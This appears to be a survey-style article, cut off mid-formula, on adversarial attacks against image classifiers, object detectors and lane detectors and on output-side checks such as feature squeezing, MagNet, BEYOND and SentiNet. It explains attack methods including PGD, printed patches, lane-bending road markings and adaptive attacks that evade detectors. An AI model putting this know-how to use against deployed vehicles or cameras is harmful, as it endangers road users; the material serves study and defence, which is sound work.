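# Checking the outputs of perception models to detect adversarial attacks

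## How perception models are attacked and where a defence can act

A perception model is a neural network that turns camera images into labels, boxes, masks or lane lines. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras depend on such models to find people, signs and roads. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make the model give a wrong output. The alteration can be a change in pixel values too faint for a person to notice, or a printed patch in plain view. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that adversarial examples can fool image classifiers, and researchers have since found the same weakness in object detectors, lane detectors and whole driving systems.

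Some defences clean the image before the model processes it, and others retrain the model. An output-side check, also called output moderation, tests the model's predictions and accepts, removes or flags them, without changing the image or the model. What it can achieve depends on what the model outputs and on which part of that output the attacker wants to change.

### What the models output

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. Its last layer, the softmax, produces a number between 0 and 1 for each class. The numbers add up to 1, so engineers treat them as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest number.

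An object detector has to find an unknown number of objects and locate each one. YOLOv3, one of the detectors attacked in *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), starts by producing a large set of candidate boxes. Each candidate has a centre, a width and a height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box holds any object) and a probability for every class. A confidence threshold then drops every box whose objectness multiplied by its best class probability is too low, and non-maximum suppression drops boxes that overlap heavily with a better-scoring one. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

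Lane detectors vary more in the form of their output. Sato and Chen sort them into four families in *WIP*, a 2022 workshop paper. Segmentation models label each pixel as on or off a lane line. Row-wise models select one pixel per lane line in each row of the image. Curve-fitting models output a parametric curve, such as a polynomial, and anchor-based models output a straight proposal line plus sideways offsets from it.

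*WIP*, a 2021 workshop paper by Liang, Jiao and colleagues, traces a frame from a car's front camera through the then-current version of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A convolutional network processes the image, and further layers combine the result with a state carried over from the previous frame, because lane lines change little between frames. The model outputs 192 points for each lane line, a confidence score for each line, a predicted driving path and some information about the vehicle ahead. The software fits curves to the points. A planner then computes the car's path as a weighted sum of the lane lines and the predicted path, giving the lines more weight when their confidence is high. A controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow that path, and the actuators turn the wheel.

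Actuator limits also slow an attacker down. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), the vehicles' steering could change by at most 0.25° in each 10-millisecond control step. Even if one corrupted frame makes the controller demand a 90° turn, the steering moves by no more than 1.25° before the next frame arrives, and at 45 mph the car drifts by about 0.3 millimetres. An attack on steering therefore has to succeed on many frames in a row, so a check has many chances to detect it.

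### Perturbation budgets and projected gradient descent

An attacker with no limits could trivially make a model miss a stop sign by painting the whole image black. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines a targeted adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to a genuine input x but that the model assigns to a wrong class chosen by the attacker. For an untargeted example, any wrong class is enough.

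Three norms are in common use. The table gives their values for two changes to a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel shifts by 0.03 | A black 10 × 10 square turns white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | The largest change to any one pixel | 0.03 | 1 |
| L2 | The Euclidean distance between the two images | 3 | 10 |
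| L0 | The number of pixels that differ | 10,000 | 100 |

A person would see the square far more easily than the faint shift, yet the square is a much smaller change by the L0 norm. Carlini and Wagner accept that no norm matches human perception perfectly. Papers on detectors use the L-infinity budget most, often with ε = 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Attacks can succeed with much smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an image classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

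The standard way to search inside a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. One step looks like this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves by the same small step α. The projection Π then brings the image back into the allowed set around the original x, which for an L-infinity budget means clipping any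 pixel change larger than ε. The attacker repeats this tens of times, or fewer. The older fast gradient sign method is the same attack with a single step of size ε.

PGD increases the model's loss step by step, so it could in principle get stuck at a local maximum far below the highest loss possible. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture is unproven, and the evidence for it comes from small images (handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 set).

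### Patches

An attacker who controls the image file can change every pixel by a small amount. Someone who wants to fool a camera from the street can more easily put an object in front of it. An adversarial patch is a limited region, often printable, in which the attacker may set the pixels freely. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised one patch over many images, with random positions, sizes and rotations, to raise the average probability of a chosen class, and the resulting patch did not depend on the scene. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the classifier answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

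Most defences of that time assumed that each pixel could change only slightly, and a patch breaks this assumption. But a patch confines all of the attacker's influence to one connected region, which a defender can look for.

### Attacks that create, hide or relabel an object

An attacker can make an object detector miss objects, report false ones or mislabel real ones, whereas a classifier can only get the label wrong. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow et al., 2020) describes a separate attack for each of these detector errors. All three run PGD on the detector's own training loss, but with different aims. To hide objects, the attacker sets the target to an empty list of detections. To create objects, the attacker changes the image to move the detector's output away from the correct list until false boxes fill the frame. To relabel objects, the attacker sets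 the target to the correct list with wrong classes, so a successful attack leaves the boxes where they were.

The attacks ran for ten steps with a budget of ε = 0.031. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP) on the PASCAL VOC test images. mAP summarises, on a scale of 0 to 100, how well a detector finds, places and labels objects.

| Detector | No attack | Hiding | Creating | Relabelling (least likely class) |
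|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 0.77 |

Those detectors are now outdated, but newer ones have the same weakness. Many of them use transformers. Adversarial examples made on older convolutional detectors transfer poorly to one such family, DETR, but an attacker with access to the model itself does far better. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), an earlier attack, AFOG, reduces the transformer detector DETR-R50 to 4.1 mAP, again with ε = 0.031 and ten steps.

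Patches can also produce all three effects. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector identified with confidence above 0.9 a pedestrian holding blank paper, but missed the same pedestrian when the A4 sheet carried the adversarial pattern. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes a patch that led GPT-4o, a general multimodal model, to report a stop sign that did not exist. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a physical patch that changed a YOLO detector's top prediction from bicycle (0.95) to motorbike (0.36). This attack needs only the detector's output scores.

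Many output-side checks can catch only one kind of attack. A check that tests whether each reported object is real can remove a phantom stop sign, but it cannot detect a hidden pedestrian because there is no reported object to test. Detecting a hidden object requires a second source that still reports it, such as another frame, another sensor or an altered copy of the image. A check that compares only the positions of boxes will miss a relabelled object because its box has not moved.

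### Two attacks on lane keeping

Attacks on lane detection show most directly how a wrong output becomes a wrong movement. *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a project with Tencent's Keen Security Lab, reported an attack on a Tesla Model S running Autopilot software from 2018. The researchers reverse-engineered the software to read the lane detector's input and output, then searched by computer for road markings that would produce a strong false lane but be hard to see. Stickers one centimetre wide were enough. At a crossroads, where the real lines stopped, the car followed the false line 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane. Tesla confirmed the effect and replied that drivers must pay full attention while auto-steer is on. Sato and Chen object that lane-centring systems are generally not designed for junctions without lane lines.

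Sato and colleagues had already answered that objection by attacking on marked roads. Their attack uses a patch in shades of grey that looks like a dirty road repair. It leaves the real lane lines visible but bends the lines that OpenPilot detects. They assumed full knowledge of the system and simulated the car's motion while optimising the pattern, because the bent lines steer the car and so change the next camera frame. The patch pushed the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios built from recorded drives. This took at most 0.903 seconds on average, while a driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react.

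The Keen Lab stickers create a false lane. The dirty patch does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds, because the lane is real and only its detected shape is wrong. This makes the attack harder to catch with a check that looks for false lanes. In simulation, Liang and colleagues found a useful sign of the attack: the detector's confidence in both lane lines fell sharply as the car approached the patch, before the car began to drift. OpenPilot's planner responded to the low confidence by giving more weight to the predicted path, which the patch had also bent.

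*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes other attacks on lane detection that use shadows, projected phantom lanes or backdoors planted in training data. An attack can fool a component without affecting how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a case in which attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) write that an error matters only if it persists through sensor fusion, tracking, planning and control. Planners that compute a trajectory directly from images can also be attacked. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch succeeded against all four such planners on one recorded drive, though over the full set of drives the score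 of one planner fell by at most 3.3%.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can act on the input, the model or the output. An input-side defence filters, denoises or repairs the image before the model processes it. Model hardening changes the model, chiefly by adversarial training, in which the developer runs an attack such as PGD during training and trains the model to give the correct output for the attacked images. An output-side check examines the model's predictions. The most common type, the prediction-consistency check, flags an input when predictions that should agree do not.

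Locating and masking a patch involves both the model's output and its input. The defender often finds the patch by observing how the predictions respond when parts of the image change, then covers the patch in the input image and runs the model again.

Jing and colleagues proposed several defences against their own sticker attack. Developers could add attacked images to the training data, or reject detected lines that are too thin or turn too sharply. Rejecting such lines is a simple form of lane verification, which classifies each reported lane as real or fake. Jing and colleagues also suggested that the car should warn the driver and hand over control. Any check that only raises an alarm needs a fallback like this, because the alarm does not give the car the correct lane.

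Consistency checks were already the most common type of defence in driving research by 2022. *SoK* (Shen, Wang et al., 2022), a survey of attacks and defences for self-driving systems, counted nine defences in eight papers. Six cross-checked results against other measurements, the driving context or physical regularities, and the other three were meant to make the model more robust.

### How to score a check

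Most checks compute a score for each input and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. The false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of genuine inputs or detections that the check flags. The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of attacked inputs or fake detections that it accepts. Both rates describe the check, not the detector being checked, whose false negatives are the objects it fails to find.

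The counts below are invented for illustration. The check receives 1,000 genuine frames and 100 attacked ones.

| Threshold | Genuine, flagged | Genuine, accepted | Attacked, flagged | Attacked, accepted | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.5) | 20 | 980 | 80 | 20 | 2% | 20% |
| Loose (0.3) | 100 | 900 | 95 | 5 | 10% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more attacks but causes 80 more false alarms. To compare checks without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the share of attacks detected against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and report the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means the check separates attacked inputs from genuine ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one.

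A check can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms to be usable in a car. At 20 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 2% produces 1,440 false alarms an hour if the system acts on each frame separately. Attacks are also rare, and if one frame in 10,000 carries an attack, the strict threshold above gives about 250 false alarms for every attacked frame it catches. The false-alarm rate at the threshold a system would use is therefore more informative than the AUC. Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm can lower that rate.

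All of these figures also depend on which attacks the evaluator tried. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to try to fool the model and the check together. A miss rate measured on attacks that ignore the check may be a poor estimate of the miss rate on adaptive attacks. Three of the eight defence papers in the survey by Shen and colleagues reported a test against an adaptive attack.

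## The case for comparing predictions on altered copies of an image

A photograph of a dog still looks like a dog after slight blurring or a small loss of colour detail, and an accurate classifier usually gives it the same label. The label of an attacked image is often less stable, because the attacker has tuned many pixel values together to push the model's output into another class, and even a mild change to the image disturbs that tuning. A prediction-consistency check can use this difference by running the model on the image and on an altered copy, and flagging the image if the two predictions are far apart.

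The alteration has to undo attacks without changing predictions on genuine images. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) measured both effects in *Feature Squeezing*. They used eleven methods to attack a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and its average accuracy on the attacked images was 2.27%. Lightly smoothing those images raised accuracy to 77.27%, but smoothing genuine images lowered accuracy on them from 94.84% to 89.29%. A defender who classified only smoothed images would have to accept that drop, whereas a detector can keep the original prediction for every image it accepts, so smoothing harms its results on genuine images only when it causes a false alarm.

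### Feature squeezing step by step

Xu and colleagues used three alterations. They call each one a squeezer because it turns many slightly different images into the same image, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to vary the input.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to a coarser scale. To keep i bits, it multiplies a pixel value between 0 and 1 by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.15 to 0.45, rounding removes the change because both values become 0. With five bits, 0.38 and 0.39 both become 0.387, but 0.40 and 0.41 round to different values that are further apart than the originals.

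Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, typically 2 × 2 pixels. It works best against attackers who change a few pixels drastically, because isolated extreme values have little effect on the median. Non-local smoothing searches a wider area, such as 13 × 13 pixels, for small patches that resemble each other and averages them. Noise tends to cancel out in the average, while edges stay sharp.

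The model then makes a prediction for the original image and for each squeezed copy. The score is the largest difference:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_k \lVert g(x) - g(s_k(x)) \rVert_1$$

Here g(x) is the list of class probabilities from the softmax layer, and s_k is the k-th squeezer. The L1 norm sums the absolute differences across classes. It is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 2 when each puts all its probability on a different class. Half the score is the share of probability that has moved between classes. Xu and colleagues took the maximum across squeezers because different squeezers undo different attacks and the defender does not know which attack to expect. The drawback is that, on a genuine image, the maximum also picks out whichever squeezer distorts the prediction most.

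To set the threshold, the defender scores a set of genuine images and picks a value that no more than 5% of the scores exceed. This step needs no attacked images, so the threshold is not fitted to the attacks the defender knows. For ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, the threshold was 1.2128, which means the check flags an image only if squeezing moves more than about 61% of the probability.

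The table gives an invented example with three classes (dog, cat, fox). Both images show a dog, and the attacker wants the label "cat".

| Version of the image | Genuine image | Difference | Attacked image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | | 0.05, 0.92, 0.03 | |
| 5-bit colour | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20, 0.76, 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Median smoothing | 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.81, 0.15, 0.04 | 1.54 |
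| Non-local smoothing | 0.84, 0.11, 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.58, 0.38, 0.04 | 1.08 |

For the median copy of the attacked image, the difference is |0.05 − 0.81| + |0.92 − 0.15| + |0.03 − 0.04| = 1.54. This is above the threshold of 1.2128, so the check flags the image. The genuine image scores 0.20 and passes. Non-local smoothing also restored the label "dog", but its difference of 1.08 would not have triggered the check on its own, so a change of label does not guarantee an alarm with a threshold this high.

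### Detection and false-alarm rates

Xu and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, including MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They applied up to eleven attacks to these images and added an equal number of genuine images. They set the threshold on half of the data and measured performance on the other half.

| Dataset | Threshold | Attacks detected | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
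|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 1.85% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 15.47% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 14.06% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

These are good results for a method that requires no training and doesn't change the model, but the classifiers were from 2017 and the attackers did not know about the check. The false-alarm rate on ImageNet exceeded the 5% target, so a threshold set on a few hundred genuine images did not carry over exactly to a few hundred others.

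The detection rates count only attacks that fooled the classifier. The check also flagged 20% to 25% of the attacked images that did not fool the classifier, several times the rate for genuine images. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage for online services, because an attacker who tries many images may trigger alarms before finding one that works, and the operator can then block the attacker.

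Combining squeezers helped most on MNIST, where one-bit colour alone caught 90.3% of attacks, 2 × 2 median smoothing alone caught 86.8%, and the two together caught 98.2%. Combining them added little on CIFAR-10, where the median filter alone caught 83.6% and the full set of three caught 84.5%.

The check also depends on how good the classifier is. In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), the same researchers used the median filter with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was only 78.3% accurate. The check caught 95% of the attacks but also flagged 20% of genuine images. They attributed the false alarms to the classifier, whose predictions on many genuine images were already unstable. Better classifiers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Convolutional networks can change their output when a genuine image shifts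 by a few pixels or rotates slightly (*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, 2026), which can cause a false alarm.

### Why two older attacks were harder to detect

Detection rates differed greatly between attacks, which the overall rates don't show. The Carlini–Wagner attacks, the strongest available in 2017, search for the smallest change that produces the wrong label with a chosen margin. On the two colour datasets, the combined check caught at least 91% of the adversarial images from every variant of these attacks. It did far worse against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM), which are older and need much less computation.

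| Attack | CIFAR-10, detected | ImageNet, detected |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 55.0% | 64.4% |

Xu and colleagues were surprised by this. They suspected that the two older attacks make larger changes, while their squeezers are suited to removing small ones. That explanation fits FGSM, but their measurements are evidence against it for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM's largest change to any pixel in an image averaged 0.008, and its L2 distance was 0.368. The L-infinity version of Carlini–Wagner (aimed at the next class) made larger changes by both measures, 0.012 and 0.446, yet the check caught 98% of those images.

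A more likely reason is what each attack optimises. A Carlini–Wagner attack tries to change the image as little as possible and stops once the wrong label has the required margin, so a little smoothing can reverse the result. A BIM attack keeps raising the model's loss for as many steps as it is allowed, which can push the image so far past the class boundary that smoothing does not bring it back.

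BIM is projected gradient descent without the random starting point. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard test, is therefore closer to the attacks the check detects poorly than to those it detects well.

### MagNet: a learned copy in place of a fixed filter

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, independently proposed a similar comparison, but trained a network to make the altered copy. An autoencoder compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If it has seen only genuine images in training, it should rebuild genuine images well and attacked ones poorly. MagNet flags an image when the rebuilt copy differs too much from it. A second detector compares the classifier's predictions p and q on the image and the rebuilt copy, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

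$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the classifier is almost certain of the same class for both images, the divergence is close to 0, which hides smaller differences between the predictions. Meng and Chen therefore divided the classifier's raw scores by 10 or 40 before the softmax to spread out the probabilities.

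MagNet sends the classifier a rebuilt copy of each image that passes its detectors, so it is partly an input-side defence. Its published success rates were at least 92.0% for every attack tested on MNIST and between 76.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10. An attack counted as stopped if MagNet flagged the image or the classifier labelled the rebuilt copy correctly.

To compare just the detectors fairly, Xu and colleagues ran both methods on the same attacked images and raised their own thresholds until the false-alarm rates matched MagNet's.

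| Dataset | False-alarm rate of both | Feature squeezing, detected | MagNet, detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

Neither method performs better on both datasets. For a car or a robot, it is more useful to know how much detection falls as false alarms become rarer. Reducing feature squeezing's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.93% to 1.28% lowered its detection rate by about 23 percentage points.

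Meng and Chen conceded that MagNet became less accurate when the attacker knew its parameters. They argued that the classifier and its defence together form a new classifier, which also has adversarial examples. As a partial remedy, they proposed training many different autoencoders and picking one at random for each image, so that an attacker cannot prepare for a particular one. Xu and colleagues identified another weakness, which is that an attacker can compute gradients through all of MagNet, including the autoencoder.

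### Stronger attacks that ignore the check

An attacker can beat feature squeezing without knowing it is there. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, ran ordinary attacks against the published detectors with the original thresholds and raised one setting. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, that setting is κ (kappa), the margin by which the wrong class must outscore all others. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10. The table gives the share of 100 CIFAR-10 images for which the attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

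| κ | Any wrong label | Least likely label | Average largest pixel change (any wrong label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 0.033 |
| 30 | 78% | 6% | 0.073 |
| 50 | 96% | 94% | 0.130 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 0.243 |

Even at κ = 10, about a third of the attacks evaded detection when the attacker accepted any wrong label. In their main tests of the combined detectors, Xu and colleagues had used Carlini–Wagner attacks only with a chosen target label, which is harder for the attacker. BIM, which Sharma and Chen call I-FGSM, succeeded on every image with a largest pixel change of 0.070, or about 18 of 255 brightness steps. That is more than twice the usual limit of 0.031, but Sharma and Chen judged the distortion minimal. On MNIST, BIM needed changes so large that they clearly distorted the digits.

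These results fit the explanation for the weak BIM figures. The check detects images just across a class boundary, and an attacker can avoid that position by changing the image slightly more, within the allowed limit. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, also from 2018, reports weaknesses in MagNet against attacks that minimise the total change over all pixels.

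### An adaptive attack and the authors' reply

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed an attack specifically for feature squeezing. Their optimiser used gradients from both the original image and its median-smoothed copy to look for a small change that made the classifier wrong on both. Rounding to fewer bits gives no useful gradient, so they left that squeezer out of the search and included it only when computing the score. They repeated the search from different random starting points and kept only results with a score under 0.3076, the threshold in an early version of feature squeezing.

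The attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image that He and colleagues tried. The attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the originals' 0.225, so by this check they appeared more trustworthy than the originals. Fooling the check did require larger changes to the images than fooling an undefended classifier. The average L2 distance from the original rose from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10, but He and colleagues still considered these changes small.

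Xu and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper. They ran the attack on their own MNIST classifier with their current threshold of 0.0029, which is about a hundred times stricter.

| Defence and attack (MNIST) | Any wrong label | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed squeezers, unlimited changes | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed squeezers, changes clipped at ε = 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
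| Random cutoff, unlimited changes | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs at once | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Their main objection was that He and colleagues had set no limit on the size of the change. The successful attacks in the first row changed some pixels by about 0.8 or 0.9 on average, nearly the full range from black to white. When changes were clipped at 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, almost none succeeded. However, this attack minimises the L2 distance, so clipping it does not give the best possible attack within an L-infinity limit of 0.3. The success rates of 0% and 1% are therefore a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

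They also tried randomising the one-bit squeezer, which normally turns a pixel white if its value is above 0.5. Drawing that cutoff at random around 0.5 for each run cut the attack's success rate to between 7.6% and 17%. An attacker who optimised against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together regained much of the lost success rate, and when targeting the least likely class did slightly better than against the fixed squeezers. The images became more distorted, and many were unrecognisable.

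The reply covers only MNIST, because the researchers had no version of non-local smoothing that worked with their attack code. MNIST is the easiest case for this defence because its digits are almost purely black and white, so squeezing hardly affects genuine images and the threshold can be tiny. The thresholds for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are about 400 times higher, so an attacker can let more than half the probability move between the original and the squeezed copies without raising an alarm. The randomised defence has no corresponding result on colour images, and Sharma and Chen's attacks suggest that fixed squeezers would do badly on colour images even at modest distortions.

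### Rotations, flips and frequency filters

Later researchers tried many other alterations. Moving or rotating an image changes which parts of the network process which pixel values, and can disrupt a finely tuned perturbation without blurring the image. A frequency filter removes the fine detail that contains many attacks' perturbations, much as JPEG compression does. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested nine kinds of alteration on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*. They set each threshold to maximise the product of the detection rate and the share of genuine images accepted. These are some of their results.

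| Alteration | Carlini–Wagner, detected | FGSM, detected | BIM, detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit colour | 100% | 41% | 9% | 33% |
| Median smoothing | 99% | 77% | 53% | 12% |
| Maximum smoothing | 96% | 71% | 88% | 21% |
| Frequency filter (keeps 0.9 of each dimension) | 98% | 84% | 13% | 8% |
| Shift by one pixel | 100% | 78% | 32% | 9% |
| Horizontal flip | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
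| Rotation by −10° | 96% | 74% | 58% | 10% |

The pattern from 2017 also appears with a different classifier and different alterations. Almost any alteration, even a shift by a single pixel, reveals a Carlini–Wagner attack, while BIM attacks usually go undetected. The exception in the table is maximum smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the brightest one nearby, but it also flags a fifth of genuine images.

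Liu and colleagues then trained a small neural network, AdvJudge, to combine the nine differences into one verdict. Its AUC was 0.97, against 0.90 for the best single alteration, and it detected 94% of attacks. But AdvJudge is trained on attacked images, and not needing them is one of the main attractions of feature squeezing. The training and test sets also contained the same three attacks, all aimed only at the classifier, so these results don't measure how well AdvJudge would detect a new attack or an adaptive one.

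There is some evidence that this comparison can resist informed attackers. Liu and colleagues cite a rotation-based detector whose developers reported nearly 99% accuracy against Carlini–Wagner attacks in a white-box setting. But an attacker can compute gradients through a rotation or a flip more easily than through rounding, and can search for a change that fools the model in every orientation.

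Patches pose this problem even when the attacker doesn't know about the check. Brown and colleagues trained their "toaster" sticker to keep causing the same wrong prediction under many of the alterations that these checks use. An attack on a moving camera must also keep working as the viewing angle and distance change from frame to frame. So the assumption that attacked images are fragile holds best for faint, minimal changes to an image file and worst for printed attacks on the road.

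### Comparing an image with its neighbours in a second model

In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) proposed a more elaborate check, BEYOND. It makes 50 altered copies of the image, or "neighbours", using changes such as rotation and colour shifts. It passes them to a second network trained by self-supervised learning, which teaches a network, without labels, to give an image and its altered copies similar internal representations.

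BEYOND then counts how many copies the second network gives the same label that the original classifier gave the image. It also counts how many copies have a representation close to that of the image, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. If either count is too low, BEYOND flags the image. It sets the thresholds using only genuine images, to give a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The developers support the second test with a short derivation. Let f be the second network's representation, δ the attacker's perturbation and W the alteration, treated as a linear map. If the network represents the genuine image x and its copy Wx almost identically, then to a first approximation:

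$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(W(x+\delta)) \rVert \;\geq\; \Big|\, \lVert \nabla f(x)\,\delta \rVert - \lVert \nabla f(x)\,W\delta \rVert \,\Big|$$

The left side is the distance between the attacked image and its copy. The first term on the right is the effect of the perturbation on the image, and the second is its effect on the copy. If the alteration weakens the perturbation, the two terms differ and the attacked image lies far from its copy. The derivation assumes this weakening, based on earlier experiments. An adaptive attacker would look for a δ that the alteration does not weaken. With such a δ, the right side is close to zero and the inequality no longer guarantees a large distance.

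The developers also argue that an adaptive attacker faces conflicting goals, because fooling the labels of the copies takes a large perturbation, which disturbs the representation. But the second test compares the attacked image only with its own copies, since BEYOND never receives the genuine image. A perturbation that moved the representations of the image and all its copies to the same wrong place would pass both tests. Whether one exists within a small budget would have to be tested experimentally. The developers tested BEYOND with PGD and with Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed for detectors, and reported that BEYOND beat earlier detectors by a large margin, though a later re-evaluation has challenged its robustness.

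BEYOND has two practical drawbacks. First, on ImageNet, the second network labels 68.30% of genuine images correctly and the classifier 80.86%, so the two must disagree on at least an eighth of genuine images. To keep false alarms at 5%, the label test has to pass images even when many of their copies disagree. Second, the check needs 51 passes through the second network for each image, or about 1,000 a second for a camera at 20 frames a second. Feature squeezing with three squeezers needs three extra passes through the model.

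### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors keep the basic comparison but change the alteration or the measure of disagreement. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes a check that slides a mask across the image and runs the classifier at each position. It combines the resulting confidences into one entropy score, which is higher when predictions are unstable, and flags images that score above a threshold. Attacked images had significantly higher scores than their genuine counterparts. Other defences use agreement across masks to obtain a proof, which this check does not offer.

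*From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) discusses ADDITION, a method that adds random noise to an image, removes it with a denoiser and compares the predictions before and after. It notes that ADDITION is ineffective against some perturbations. *AEGIS* (2026) argues more broadly that most detectors in this family rely on a few measures of instability and ignore what the scene means. An attack that changes the content of an image in a plausible way could therefore produce a wrong but stable prediction.

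A defender could also simply flag every image on which the model's confidence is low, without comparing altered copies. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce high-confidence errors because a confidence threshold would easily reject the others. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* proposes a score that combines agreement between copies with the change in confidence, and treats single-pass confidence as a baseline that any such score has to beat. The extra computation for a consistency check is useful only against attacks that the model classifies with high confidence. Sharma and Chen's results show that those attacks also become harder for feature squeezing to catch as the attacker demands a larger margin.

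## The case for finding the attacked region

Printed patches often survive the alterations that prediction-consistency checks use. But a patch that works in any scene has to outweigh everything else in the image from a small area. The defender can therefore search for a small region with unusual influence on the prediction or unusual pixel patterns. After finding one, the defender can raise an alarm, or cover the region and run the model again.

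### SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) checks an image classifier's output by testing whether adding a suspicious region to other images gives them the same label. It assumes that the attack is localised (confined to one small connected region) and universal (the same pattern works on many images), like the "toaster" sticker of Brown and colleagues.

SentiNet first finds the region behind the prediction, using a method called Grad-CAM. The late layers of a convolutional classifier contain a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the image each learned feature appears. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score of a class depends on each map and adds up the maps with those weights:

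$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

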